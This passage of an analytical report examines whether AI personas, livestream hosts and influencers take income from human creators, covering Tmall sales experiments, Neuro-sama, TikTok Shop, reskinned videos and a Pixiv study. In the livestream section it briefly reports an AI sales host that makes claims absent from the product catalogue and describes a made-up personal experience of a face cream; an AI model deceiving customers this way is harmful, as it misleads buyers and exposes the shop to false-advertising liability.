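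Like the replicas of livestream sellers, a creator's chatbot may take sales from her or draw customers from less famous creators. The outcome depends on whether it answers fans who used to buy her messages or people she never had time for.

### Rivals made from a creator's own pictures

An invented persona may win fans without copying a particular performer. An operator can also build such a persona from a creator's photos or videos, and then she loses control of her image as well as possible sales. Adult creators are probably easy to copy because they need to advertise, which puts many pictures of them in public.

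An operator can use a face swap to copy a creator's video, keeping her body and movement and changing only the face, so fans and moderators may not recognise the source. Fanvue permits face-swapped content but requires the account holder to verify the real model behind it, and it prohibits material taken from other creators without their permission. Moderators can enforce these rules only if they notice that the video was made from footage of a real person.

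Buyers can also pay someone else to make the copy. Civitai, a site where people share image models, has a "Bounties" feature that lets users offer payment for something they want made. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines every public request made there over 14 months. Most were for tools that steer a model towards content it hadn't learned to produce. Sexual and other "not safe for work" requests increased steadily until they were a majority. Some users asked for explicit deepfakes of real people, although Civitai's rules prohibited them.

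This is good evidence that people will pay to have such copies made. It is weaker evidence that creators lose income, because a person who orders a deepfake may want it for private use or harassment and may never have been a potential subscriber.

According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai later banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses, citing payment processors and new legislation. The ban removes a convenient source of ready-made tools, but operators with enough pictures of someone can still train a model themselves.

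Verification doesn't always keep copies off the main platforms either. In January 2026, strangers told Kylie Brewer that somebody had opened an OnlyFans page in her name. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* (2026) reports that harassers had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make nude images of her and put them on the account. OnlyFans's rules should have prevented this, since the AI images didn't show a verified account owner. The article doesn't describe Brewer as an adult creator, so the harm to her was abuse and humiliation rather than lost subscribers. A fake account could also take paying fans from someone who does sell nude images.

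### Has anyone measured the loss?

None of these figures or investigations measures AI's causal effect on adult creators' earnings. OnlyFans's accounts and the estimates for Fanvue are totals, Ghosh and colleagues counted requests, and the journalists described individual cases. Interviews with sex workers could show how creators discover copies and how much time they spend getting them removed. They would be less useful for counting lost subscribers, because a creator can see that a fan has cancelled but usually not why.

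Fansly's June 2025 ban might make a better test possible. A difference-in-differences study could follow the same human creators on Fansly for a year before and a year after the ban, and compare them with similar creators on OnlyFans, which already excluded invented personas. If photorealistic personas had been taking subscribers on Fansly, human creators there should have gained subscribers relative to those on OnlyFans once the personas left.

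Such a study would need earnings for individual accounts and would have to account for the other rules Fansly changed. It could also miss real losses. If fans followed their favourite AI characters to Fanvue, human creators on Fansly would gain little from the ban, even if those characters had originally taken fans from them.

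## Can AI hosts replace human livestreamers?

AI hosts can already do much of the routine work of selling goods on camera, especially at hours when a shop would otherwise have nobody on air. It is less clear whether they sell as well as people do, because the best experiments used technology now several years old. Only one AI character, Neuro-sama, has plainly succeeded at entertaining an audience, and its human developer performs alongside it.

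### The Tmall experiments

In live selling, a host shows products on camera, answers viewers' comments and urges them to buy through an on-screen link. The Chinese market was worth 4.9 trillion yuan ($691 billion) in 2023, according to Sixth Tone's *How AI Hosts Flooded China’s Livestream Platforms*. Celebrity hosts get most of the attention, but shops' own channels, which ordinary employees often present, made 52% of live sales in 2024, according to *The Streamer Selection Strategy for Live Streaming Sales* (2025).

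The most careful evidence on sales comes from *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, which Yahui Liu, Yanwen Wang and two colleagues published in Information Systems Research. They first compared sales of 328 products from a popular fashion retailer on Tmall, one of the world's largest shopping sites, before and after the retailer introduced AI hosts. AI hosts promoted 72 of the products, human hosts promoted 74, and 182 had no host, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet*.

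Human hosts raised sales substantially. Products with AI hosts did slightly better than products with no livestream, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the abstract in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper in the journal of Information Systems* (2025).

The researchers did not assign hosts to products at random. If the retailer gave its human hosts the clothes it expected to sell well, the human advantage would look bigger than it was. With only 72 products, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the AI hosts.

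The second experiment avoided the assignment problem by randomizing. The researchers worked with a new online grocery retailer on Tmall, starting with a basic cartoon-like host and adding features to make it more human. Answering viewers' questions better in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. A lottery, in which viewers could win prizes during the broadcast, raised them by 17% and 70%. Making the host's voice and face more human helped less. Only the version with better answers sold as much as human hosts.

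The 25% rise in units sold is a safer figure to rely on than the 86% rise in revenue. Together, the two figures imply that the average item brought in nearly 50% more than before. Perhaps viewers who could ask questions bought more expensive goods, but a few large orders could also have raised the total at a new shop.

The grocery result may explain the fashion result. A host who recites a script adds little to what a shopper can already read on the product page, whatever the host looks like. A shopper who can ask whether something will suit her gets information she didn't have, which matters a lot for clothes.

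### What newer AI hosts can do

The paper's identification number begins with 2023, which suggests that the researchers submitted it that year. The fashion retailer therefore probably used its AI hosts before ChatGPT-style models were common in live selling, though the grocery experiment may have come later, while the researchers were revising the paper. Language models have since become much better at answering questions, so the finding that AI hosts barely sell anything is probably out of date.

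*Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes a newer system for selling beauty products. It reads a sales script aloud, stops to reply when a viewer comments, and then resumes at the sentence where it stopped. For each comment, a language model writes six possible replies and a scoring program picks one. On a powerful chip, the spoken reply starts about 1.6 seconds after the comment, within the roughly two seconds that Chen considers the limit for a live show. The company behind the system has also run the host unattended in English on the streaming site Twitch, where it promotes the company's own product.

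Chen, who founded the company, tested the quality of the replies rather than sales. Three volunteers rated the replies higher than those of general-purpose models on most measures, but not on fluency. About one reply in seven contained a factual claim that wasn't in the product catalogue. A Chinese lawyer told Sixth Tone that whoever operates an AI host is legally liable for its false advertising, so such claims are a risk for a shop. In one example, the system recommended a face cream by describing a made-up personal experience of it.

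The commercial reports are more favourable to AI hosts, but they come from companies with a financial interest in them. 404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* describes an AI saleswoman that promotes Brother printers on the shopping site Taobao at all hours, even when nobody is watching. PLTFRM, the marketing company that made it, told 404 Media that its AI hosts consistently outsell people. Brother reported that its livestream sales had risen 30% since the switch to AI.

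An AI host can raise total sales by working longer hours, even if it sells less per hour than human hosts did. If Brother's human hosts had worked eight hours a day and the AI host worked 24, a rise in daily sales from 100 to 130 would mean that sales per hour had fallen by more than half. Brother might still be better off, since the extra hours cost it little.

The review *From Avatars to Algorithms* (2026) covers 41 studies of virtual hosts in live selling and concentrates on what shapes consumers' responses. No one seems to have run a sales experiment like the one at the grocery shop with 2026 technology yet.

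### Using both

Many shops can use both human and AI hosts. *The Streamer Selection Strategy for Live Streaming Sales* presents a mathematical model of a brand that can use a human host, an AI host or both. The human host removes buyers' doubts about a product but can't be on air all day. The AI host reaches people at any hour but leaves some of them unsure, so more buyers return what they bought and the brand has to lower its price a little. The brand usually earns the most by using both, unless one type of host is much cheaper than the other.

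That exception could be important because the retailer JD.com says AI hosts cut the cost of running a livestream by 80% to 90%. Savings that large might make an AI-only channel the best choice even if some buyers stay doubtful. The model also assumes that AI hosts are worse at removing doubt, but the grocery experiment suggests this is true of only some of them.

Human hosts may get fewer shifts even when a brand keeps them alongside an AI host. In the model, adding an AI host generally reduces the hours the brand needs from people, because the software takes over times such as late night and early morning.

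How many human hosts are still needed also depends on how they share the work with AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* reports a randomised trial of software that helps human hosts handle more viewers' questions than they could alone. That arrangement keeps a person on every broadcast. Wang, one of the researchers behind the Tmall study, suggested to UBC News that a person could instead monitor several AI hosts and step in to answer questions. If one person monitored five broadcasts, four of the five human hosts would no longer be needed.

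### Luo Yonghao's replica

The best-known success for an AI host is still Luo Yonghao's June 2025 livestream on Baidu's platform, where his replica sold 55 million yuan of goods in six hours. Luo's usual co-host, Xiao Mu, also appeared as a replica. China Daily (2025) reported that this was the first livestream with two AI co-hosts and that it ran on Ernie, Baidu's language model. Luo's previous broadcast, a month earlier and without the replicas, sold much less, according to SAYS's *These AI Avatars Made RM32.8 Million In A Single Stream*.

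Luo's broadcast doesn't contradict the Tmall study. His viewers already knew and trusted him, so it tested whether fans would accept a copy of him, whereas an invented host starts with no fans. Brother's AI host sold $2,500 worth of printers in its first two hours, while Luo's replica sold roughly a thousand times as much per hour. Most of that gap must come from Luo's fame, the range of products and the size of the event, since the technology behind the two hosts is unlikely to differ that much.

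The comparison with Luo's own earlier broadcast is weak too. Baidu sells AI hosts, so it had a strong interest in the event's success, and the novelty probably drew people who wouldn't normally watch. A second sale by the same host on the same platform might have done better anyway. The 55 million yuan is the value of goods sold, and it is unclear how much of that customers later returned.

An interviewee in Beijing Review (2025) argued that AI hosts can't replace the top human ones, because some loyal customers are paying for the host's personal charm. He added that AI hosts can seem untrustworthy because they never hesitate or stumble over a word. An AI replica of a famous host relies on that host's charm, and the host collects the fee. Its success is therefore good evidence that famous hosts can earn money without streaming themselves, but poor evidence that a shop could replace an unknown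 human host with an AI persona that is also unknown.

Li Jiaqi, a beauty seller with more than 100 million followers who is known in China as the "Lipstick King", rejects the idea that AI could replace human hosts. In Reuters' *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026), he called AI "always yesterday's version of me", though he could imagine an AI version of himself keeping viewers company overnight. Some influencers have faced a backlash after revealing that an AI copy was appearing in their place.

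### Jobs and pay

Pay for some Chinese hosts was falling before AI hosts were any good. DailyAI's *AI live stream influencers taking over Chinese e-commerce* (2023) quotes Xiao Zhong, who sells clothes on livestreams in Hangzhou, as saying that full-time hosts like him were doing well but hourly pay for part-timers had roughly halved. The article also cites data from the research firm iiMedia showing a fall in average pay, but other accounts of iiMedia's data give a different size for the fall, so only the direction is usable.

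AI was probably not the main cause at that point. The market grew by 35% in 2023, which should have pushed pay up, but Hangzhou alone had nearly 50,000 hosts, so the likelier explanation is that income was spread across too many of them. If AI hosts of that period sold little more than an empty channel, as the Tmall study suggests, they can't have taken many customers from human hosts. Some shops may still have switched to AI hosts because they were cheap, before finding out how badly they sold.

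AI hosts have become much more common since then. They presented livestreams for more than 5,000 brands during JD.com's June 2024 shopping festival, according to Sixth Tone. JD.com made its AI hosts free for merchants in December 2025 and told Reuters that use surged within three months. Consumer spending has also been weak, with Chinese retail sales growing only 0.4% in the year to August 2026, so human hosts who lose shifts now could be losing them because of the economy, AI or both.

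Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of hosts who lost work to AI. JD.com's decision could help produce one, because it suddenly made AI hosts cheaper on one platform. Researchers could compare hiring by shops that sell mainly on JD.com with hiring by similar shops on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which bans fully AI-generated livestreams. They would have to exclude shops that sell on both, and there are probably many.

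Hosts who read from a script on a shop's own channel are the most likely to lose work. Ashley Dudarenok, who runs a digital consultancy, told Reuters that human hosts wouldn't disappear, but the less successful ones would need better tools or a new occupation. Lu Lin, a 23-year-old host at a Shanghai agency, thinks people answer shoppers' questions better. She said that if a shopper gave their height and weight, AI might just name a size, while a person would give a more nuanced reply that builds trust. A current language model could probably do that too if the shop gave it good information about the clothes, so her advantage may not last.

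### Neuro-sama

People watch entertainment streams because they like the streamer, not to buy a product. On Twitch, they can pay for a monthly subscription to the channel or buy subscriptions for other viewers. In early January 2026, the channel with the most subscribers belonged to Neuro-sama, an animated character controlled by a language model that speaks with a synthetic voice. It had more than 160,000 subscribers, while Jynxzi, the leading human streamer, had around 74,000, according to Tubefilter's *It's happening* (2026).

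The record came during a Hype Train, a Twitch feature in which a counter climbs as long as viewers keep buying gifts and tips for the channel. Jynxzi, who had never heard of Neuro-sama, told his viewers, "Game is game, I guess." Neuro-sama had nearly 85,000 subscribers after a similar event a year earlier and almost 119,000 in December 2025. These figures overstate its lasting audience, because one fan can buy many gift subscriptions and each one expires after a month unless somebody renews it.

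The developer, a British programmer who goes by Vedal, began in 2018 with software that played the rhythm game osu!. He later gave it an animated body, a voice and a personality, and the character started talking to viewers in December 2022. The Twitch channel is in his name, and he is part of the show. Much of the comedy comes from the character mocking him, and his technical changes become material for it. After one upgrade to its memory, the character kept up a joke for weeks that he was a mosquito. He removed a sound effect of a metal pipe because the character kept playing it.

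Neuro-sama's success is partly that of its human creator, who found a new kind of act. He writes, tests and performs for the channel, and earns from it. The software replaces the person who would normally voice an animated streamer, and a human VTuber might have received some of Neuro-sama's subscriptions. But TechRadar's *Twitch's most subscribed streamer is not human* argues that fans knew the character was AI and were paying to take part in a spectacle. If so, some of that money might not have gone to another streamer even without Neuro-sama.

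Audiobook and radio listeners tend to think less of a voice once they know it is synthetic, but for fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama, the synthetic voice is part of the humor.

The character's popularity has lasted. Vedal now ranks third among the most-subscribed Twitch streamers of all time, which implies that his channel has since passed the 269,000 subscribers that the human streamer Ninja reached in 2018. Kai Cenat's record is still far higher, at more than 1.1 million. In November 2026 the character was playing Uno on stream with three human guests, according to The Daily Superchat's *Neuro-sama Plays Uno With Amalee, Geega and Matarakan*. Human streamers who appear with it get some of its audience's attention, so it isn't only a competitor to them.

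### Other AI streamers

No other AI entertainer seems to have come close. In September 2026 N3on, a 22-year-old streamer, announced his "last stream as a human being" and a round-the-clock AI version of himself on the streaming site Kick. The AI version was to use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and video software from Higgsfield. According to *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026), fans accused him of selling out, and he then told them it wasn't AI after all. It is hard to count his replica as either a success or a failure because it isn't clear what viewers were watching.

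Neuro-sama would probably have several rivals by now if better technology were enough, because anyone can rent a far stronger language model than the ones available when it began to speak. Its character and the years of jokes its fans share are probably scarcer than the technology. TechRadar makes a similar point about generic chatbots. Shared history with an audience also protects established human streamers. New streamers have less protection because, like new AI hosts, they lack that history.

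There isn't yet enough research to tell how much Neuro-sama has taken from human entertainers. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), a study of fandoms like Neuro-sama's, notes that most work on AI in livestreaming is about shopping and that research on AI entertainers is sparse. Twitch could find out fairly easily by checking whether people who subscribe to Vedal's channel then cancel subscriptions to human streamers.

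## Do brands replace human influencers with AI ones?

Most large brands say they won't hire AI influencers, and American companies' total spending on creators is still rising. Journalists have documented replacement further down the market, among people who film short product videos for a fee or a commission. There is little evidence on whether AI influencers sell as well as human ones, and the engagement figures that marketing companies publish contradict one another.

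### What a brand buys

A brand that hires an influencer reaches the influencer's audience, some of whom trust the influencer and so are easier to persuade. The brand may also get a finished video to use in its own advertisements. Linqia's *2026 State of Influencer Marketing Report* surveyed more than 200 marketers at large companies. All of them reused influencers' content elsewhere, and 81% said it did better than material the brand made itself.

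New personas have no followers, but they can still reach people because social media feeds now show many videos from accounts users don't follow. A marketer told Fortune (2026) that platforms show great content to everybody, whether its creator has 1,000 followers or 100,000. *Your Favorite Creator Isn't Real* (Moore, 2026) describes a test with Janie, a synthetic student who joined in the videos that new students at the University of Alabama post each August. Within a week, her new TikTok account had only 1,300 followers but averaged tens of thousands of views per video. Moore writes for a venture capital firm, and Janie appeared during a popular annual trend, so most new personas probably do worse.

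A brand can also buy reach from the platform. Edwards (2026) describes Meta's "partnership ads" in *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads*. A creator posts a recommendation with a link to the product, and the brand pays Meta to show the post to more people. The creator receives a contractual fee or a cut of sales. Because the brand pays for the audience separately, the creator's own following matters less, so an AI persona's lack of followers is less of a disadvantage.

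Finished video is the easiest part of an influencer's work for an AI persona to supply, and some people sell only that. Persuasion is harder because the persona has never used the products it recommends.

### Commissioned advertising video

Brands often pay people to film product videos, which the brands then post or run as advertisements. The industry calls these videos user-generated content, although the performers are paid and may not use the product. The job is closer to acting than to influencing, and it doesn't require followers.

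The publication Indicator found one such performer behind a TikTok account promoting the Tea app. In close to 300 videos with more than 60 million views, she described catching her husband, fiancé or boyfriend cheating. Indicator identified her as a professional creator from Miami whose portfolio included the same man and children as in the videos. Marketers can now use AI for this role too. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* that TikTok marketers use images of weeping AI women to promote weight-loss-drug trackers, AI companions and "wellness" services.

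Available reports suggest that marketplaces for this work are growing, whereas one would expect them to shrink if AI were wiping it out. Kyle Dulay, co-founder of the influencer marketplace Collabstr, told the trade site Net Influencer that commissioned video was seeing "explosive growth". Hello Partner's *Industry Report Reveals the 7 Influencer Marketing Trends Defining 2026* summarises Collabstr's data on more than 21,000 collaborations, which also show brands moving towards buying content, with smaller budgets.

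Growth in this market doesn't rule out losses. Smaller budgets could mean that each performer earns less, whether because of AI, more people offering the service or brands hiring beginners. Collabstr's data, like the surveys of voice actors, miss clients who use AI from the start. Nobody seems to have published a count of commissioned video jobs lost to AI.

### Sellers on TikTok Shop

The best-documented losses are among people who post product videos on TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, and earn a commission on each sale. Several outlets relayed a Business Insider report on them in July 2026. The fullest account, 凤凰网's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), says AI mainly threatens people who sell as a side job, using standard lines about price cuts and limited offers. It says influencers with large followings or small, loyal communities are much less affected. TikTok carried about 10 million of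 these product videos around one Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and the founder of a social selling company compared them to roadside billboards.

According to YPulse's *TikTok Shop is inundated with AI-generated products and influencers* (2026), some brands use AI to remake influencers' successful posts. Other brands publish hundreds of videos a month without paying creators or sending them samples. Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026) adds that TikTok's automated advertising system increasingly puts such videos in people's feeds.

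Suppose a creator's video sells $10,000 worth of a gadget at a 15% commission, so she earns $1,500. The brand then makes 20 AI versions of the video, which sell another $10,000 worth. She has lost $1,500 if those buyers would otherwise have bought through her video, and nothing if they would never have seen it, although the brand has still used her idea for free. The brand can see its own sales but can't tell from them whether she lost commission, and the creator has even less information.

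Creators who demonstrate real products told The Wall Street Journal that AI clips were taking advertising money and sales from them, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026). The reports don't include figures for how much their income has fallen.

Such creators' pay was under pressure before AI video was convincing. In early 2024, two well-known creators complained to Fortune (2024) that their high-paying deals with big brands had almost disappeared, replaced by low-paying work for merchants who wanted TikTok Shop videos. AI can't have had much to do with that decline, so some of today's losses may have the same older causes.

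### Sales and engagement

The purchase data consist mostly of individual successes. Business Insider saw a screenshot showing that one maker of AI videos had generated tens of thousands of dollars in sales. A human creator called Brown, who tries on bras and shapewear, has sold nearly $5 million of goods on TikTok Shop since November 2024, according to the fashion trade site Glossy. Journalists chose both people because they had done well, so we can learn little from their sales about how an average AI video compares with an average human one.

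An executive at the social selling company Third made a more useful comparison in the account on 凤凰网. His team tests ideas with AI characters first, then gives the ones that work to human creators, who usually do better with them. He sees many campaigns, but his company works with human creators and he gave no numbers. The humans also get only ideas that have already succeeded, while the results for the AI characters include the failures. Even so, this process leaves fewer jobs for human creators, because nobody pays them to film the ideas that fail.

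Two experiments with real brands tested persuasion under more controlled conditions. The first, with 199 people, compared a human influencer's endorsement with the brand on its own. The second, with 297 people, added a realistic AI influencer. Human endorsements raised online engagement with the brand, mainly because people's attachment to the influencer carried over to the brand. The AI influencer could also raise engagement. A good match between influencer and brand strengthened this carryover only when the influencer was human.

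If that last result holds up, humans have the biggest advantage where they are specialists, such as a runner recommending shoes. But if the second experiment split people evenly, only about 99 saw each version. Groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and detecting the effect of a good match between influencer and product takes many more people. The AI influencer may have benefited from a good match by an amount too small to show up. The experiments measured engagement, so they can't show which influencer would sell more.

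The largest recent analysis of synthetic profiles includes no human influencers. In *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues (2026) examined 157 human-like female characters on Instagram with more than 100,000 followers each. They measured the like rate (likes divided by followers) for images and videos, and also impressions (the number of times Instagram showed a post) for videos. They used each account's best post and the average of its best three.

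Characters that were obviously computer-made held only 9% of the accounts but produced 7 of the 12 videos with over 20 million impressions. Realistic characters produced 9 of the 11 videos with the highest like rates, but about 10 would be expected because they held 91% of the accounts. The obvious characters' reach is therefore more striking, though some of them are older accounts with very large followings, which also helps a video spread. The researchers call their findings descriptive, and the sample excludes failed accounts because they never reached the required 100,000 followers.

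Many of the realistic videos with high like rates came from AI video tools or from software that puts a synthetic face on a human body. With the face software, a person still did the dancing or posing, so the AI figures include some human work.

Looking less human may help an AI persona persuade. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an Australian study in which people found moderately and very human-like AI influencers creepy and less trustworthy, and were more likely to accept a message from a flat, drawn character. AI images have improved since then, and viewers who don't notice that a persona is artificial won't find it creepy for that reason.

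### Why the vendors disagree

The marketing company Twicsy found that human influencers averaged 414,754 likes per post, 5.8 times the average of 71,491 for AI influencers. Net Influencer reports that Twicsy compared 114 AI accounts with 11,400 human ones. Marketers often repeat the opposite claim, that AI influencers get three times the engagement of human ones.

Such figures can differ partly because some are rates and others are totals. Small accounts get more likes per follower than large ones, whether the influencer is human or AI. VoxBooster's *Influencer Marketing Statistics 2026* puts average engagement on Instagram at 3.86% for small influencers and 1.21% for the largest. Suppose an AI persona has 50,000 followers, a human star has 5 million, and both get the average for their size. The persona gets 1,930 likes and the star gets 60,500. One company could truthfully report that the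 AI persona's engagement rate is about three times the star's, while another could report that the star gets 31 times as many likes.

Account size may not explain Twicsy's own result, because the company says it matched each AI account with 100 humans who had similar follower counts and demographics, though it is unclear how close the match was. The human accounts averaged more than 400,000 likes, which suggests that a few celebrities pulled the average up.

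The figure also depends on which AI accounts are chosen. Twicsy found its accounts through Instagram's recommendations and a marketing database, and its list of leading "AI influencers" includes Nobody Sausage, an animated sausage, and Lu do Magalu, a Brazilian retailer's character from 2003. Neither is much like an AI-generated woman in a jeans advertisement. A company that picked a few fashionable personas at their peak would get a much higher figure.

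Novelty can raise engagement for a while. Dulay said the initial novelty of AI personas had worn off, so a comparison from their first months would overstate their appeal. Mia Zelu, an AI persona, gained 169,000 Instagram followers in about five months in 2025, helped by pictures that placed her at Wimbledon. Some commenters found the images disturbing or pointed out mistakes in them. Such comments count as engagement, and they may explain why Twicsy's AI accounts received almost as many comments as the human ones (1,953 per post against 2,049) despite far fewer likes.

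### What brands say and what they do

Surveys of marketers suggest that most brands don't want AI influencers. In Linqia's survey, 89% avoided them. *AI Influencers and Virtual Creators* (Fourmentin, 2026) reports the same percentage from a survey of nearly 900 marketers and creators, which seems to be the one the marketing platform Aspire published. In Aspire's survey, 89% of marketers refused to work with virtual influencers or AI clones of creators, while 59% used AI for tasks such as searching influencer databases. Linqia and Aspire both make money from campaigns with human creators, so they have some interest in this result.

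Collabstr's figures are harder to interpret because two sources report them differently. According to Digiday, 86% of brands on the marketplace agreed to include AI creators in their campaigns in October 2024, and 60% did so in 2025, a drop that Dulay attributed to fear of a backlash. Briefly's *How Fake AI Influencers Generate Real Cash* reports that 86% did not want to work with virtual influencers, up 30% from 2024. Digiday's version is probably right, because the drop from 86% to 60% is also a 30% change, and Briefly seems to have reversed the figures. Even so, 60% acceptance is far from 89% refusal, but a brand that lets AI creators apply for a campaign hasn't necessarily hired one, and Collabstr's customers may be smaller companies than Linqia's.

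The surveys also use the term "virtual influencers," which most marketers would take to mean characters with their own names and followers. A marketer could truthfully say they won't hire one and still use an anonymous AI "customer" in an advertisement.

A Guardian investigation published in June 2026 found brands using AI to create what looked like real customers describing their experiences, without telling viewers, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). Britain had no rule requiring brands to disclose this. The consumer group Which? told the newspaper that 70% of people in its test failed to identify all the real and fake videos correctly. OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), another software-written summary, adds that non-disclosure agreements bind the people who make this content, which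 would make lost jobs even harder to see.

The investigation shows that some brands replace human influencers with AI ones, but not how many do. The best indication of the possible scale, though ambiguous, comes from Temu, the Chinese shopping site. Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, estimated that Temu spent up to $962 million on partnership ads in the EU and Britain between January 2025 and April 2026. The group judged that 73 of Temu's top 100 creators there were probably fake. The biggest, "Ya Lili", posted AI-generated videos with more than a billion views.

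A fake account is not always an AI persona, because someone can run one with stolen or ordinary footage. The classification is also uncertain. Exactly 73 of the 100 accounts had changed their names at least once, which suggests that the classification relied heavily on name changes, but real people also rename accounts. Temu is also unusual, because partnership ads made up about 66% of its ads, compared with around 2% for other advertisers. Luke Stillman, a media consultant, suspected that Temu would get better returns from a different kind of campaign.

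Some of this advertising work might never have gone to a human. 404 Media describes a lawsuit over hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads in which AI "doctors" allegedly exaggerated the benefits of a supplement. A real doctor would have risked losing their licence, so the seller may not have found a human to do it.

Total spending does not suggest that brands are generally moving away from human creators. The Influencer Marketing Factory's *Creator Economy Report 2026* (2026) cites a projection that American advertisers will spend $43.9 billion on creators in 2026, up 18% from $37.1 billion. But that total includes money paid to platforms to promote creators' posts, so creators' own income may be growing more slowly.

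### Contracts that forbid AI

Some companies now forbid their paid promoters from using AI. The household appliance maker SharkNinja warned sellers who earn commission on its products that they would lose it if they promoted those products with AI-generated content, according to EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop’s affiliate playbook*. Its chief commercial officer said the company wanted real people using real products.

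Peterson reported in November 2026 that Kurt Stadelman, who manages talent at the marketing firm Pearpop, had said at a Digiday event that he was seeing more and more similar clauses in influencer contracts. He said creators welcome the clauses because they see them as a commitment to human-made work. Deciding what counts as AI is difficult, and Pearpop has had to specify several times that creators may still use it in the background, for example to develop a script or analyse how past videos performed.

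A strict ban on AI use would exclude most creators. *The creator economy's stance on AI is shifting* (Mercante, 2026) cites a November 2025 poll in which 87% of creators had increased their use of AI in making content over the previous year. Brands worry partly about how a post looks to the public, since they don't want platforms to flag it as AI.

These clauses protect human work less than they seem to, because they bind the creator, and nothing in the ones Stadelman described stops the brand from generating its own videos. Usage rights matter more for protecting human work. Stadelman advised creators never to let a brand use their content forever, because doing so can hurt later deals with rival brands. Depending on its wording, a permanent licence could also let a brand rework old footage with AI years later.

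### Copies of working influencers

In January 2026 Gracie Nielson, a fashion influencer with more than 600,000 followers, found a TikTok video that copied one of hers shot for shot. *AI influencers are here* (2026) reports that the woman in it had a different face but wore the same outfit, struck a familiar pose and stood in what looked like a corner of Nielson's home.

People have been putting generated faces on real models' videos since at least 2024, when 404 Media found accounts doing it. Two days after the Australian model Ella Cervetto published a video, one account posted it with a new face. A single AI influencer could use the bodies of many women.

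Later cases show that AI personas can copy almost any part of a performance. In 2025 one repeated a video by Ali Palmer, a creator in Dallas, word for word, including her "ums", and got more than 200,000 views, according to NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025). In Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026), a doctor says that an account took dozens of her videos, used AI to give her an American accent, and used the videos to sell hair products. Some of the creators copied have few means of responding. Black Enterprise relays a Glamour report on AI personas built from Black women's videos, including a dance that a creator in Sierra Leone had posted nearly four years earlier.

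Human influencers can also use AI to copy other creators' content. TheGrio's *Black influencer speaks out after a white influencer steals her content* (2026) reports Tatiana Elizabeth's complaint that another influencer had used AI to put her own face on Elizabeth's photo.

The BBC investigated the practice, known as "reskinning", in November 2026. According to 新京报's *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改* (2026), the BBC found that a Facebook account for a guitarist called "Mila Vasari", who appears not to exist, had copied at least three performances by the British guitarist Sophie Lloyd, with the same music, movements and facial expressions. Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian who dances in a suit while holding a teacup, found a copy of one of his videos with an AI rabbit in his place. The copy got millions of views, more than the original, and the account that posted it also advertised courses on making money from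 AI content.

None of these reports measures lost income, but one creator explained how it would happen. Julia Jasunas, an American comedian whose jokes AI accounts have copied, said comedians post clips to persuade people to buy tickets to their shows. A viewer who thinks the joke belongs to an AI character has no reason to look for her shows. Meta says it alerts people when somebody reposts their video without permission, and Instagram is developing ways to detect copies that keep the words but change the picture. Alwyn Cruz, who tracks AI music accounts, said that when a platform closes one, its operator can soon open another.

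## How does a flood of cheap AI work affect creators who do not use it?

In several markets, creators who never used AI have produced less, sold less or earned less per work since AI work arrived. The best evidence comes from illustrations, stock images and self-published novels. In music streaming, AI tracks now make up around half of new uploads on one service, but royalty losses so far look very small.

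These markets all sell works more than personalities, so the findings probably apply best to creators whose customers care little about who is performing, such as narrators of corporate videos or people who film product clips. The findings may be a poor guide to what happens to streamers with loyal viewers.

Researchers can learn more about works, though, because platforms keep a dated record of every picture or book, often with a category and an AI label. Researchers can use these records to follow thousands of creators who never used AI. Nobody has done that for voice actors, adult creators or livestreamers.

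### Do human artists produce less?

Pixiv is a Japanese site where artists post anime- and manga-style pictures, mostly for free, to attract subscribers and commissions. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI service that was unusually good at this style. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. The generator gave slightly different results each time, which is fine for a single picture, but a comic character needs the same hair and clothes in every panel.

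Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this gap for a difference-in-differences study in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They compared uploads from April 2021 to March 2023 by about 675,000 illustrators and about 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had moved together until the launch, after which illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The average illustrator had been posting about one and a half pictures a month, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer picture every six months.

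Fewer than 0.5% of these established illustrators went on to post mostly AI pictures, though the researchers couldn't see who used AI for rough sketches. Most of the AI pictures came from about 23,000 newcomers, who each posted an average of 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as the established illustrators did.

Viewers on Pixiv bookmark pictures they want to keep. New bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, a much bigger drop than in uploads. Bookmarks don't earn artists money directly, but artists sell subscriptions and commissions to people who have noticed their work.

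The pattern across subjects suggests that the drop came from competition rather than general gloom about AI. Most Pixiv artists draw characters from existing franchises such as Pokémon, and AI pictures flooded some franchises much more than others. The estimates imply that bookmarks per picture fell about 38% further in a franchise with 50 new AI pictures for every 100 illustrations that people used to post than in one with 10. The same pattern in uploads was weaker and could be chance (p = 0.075).

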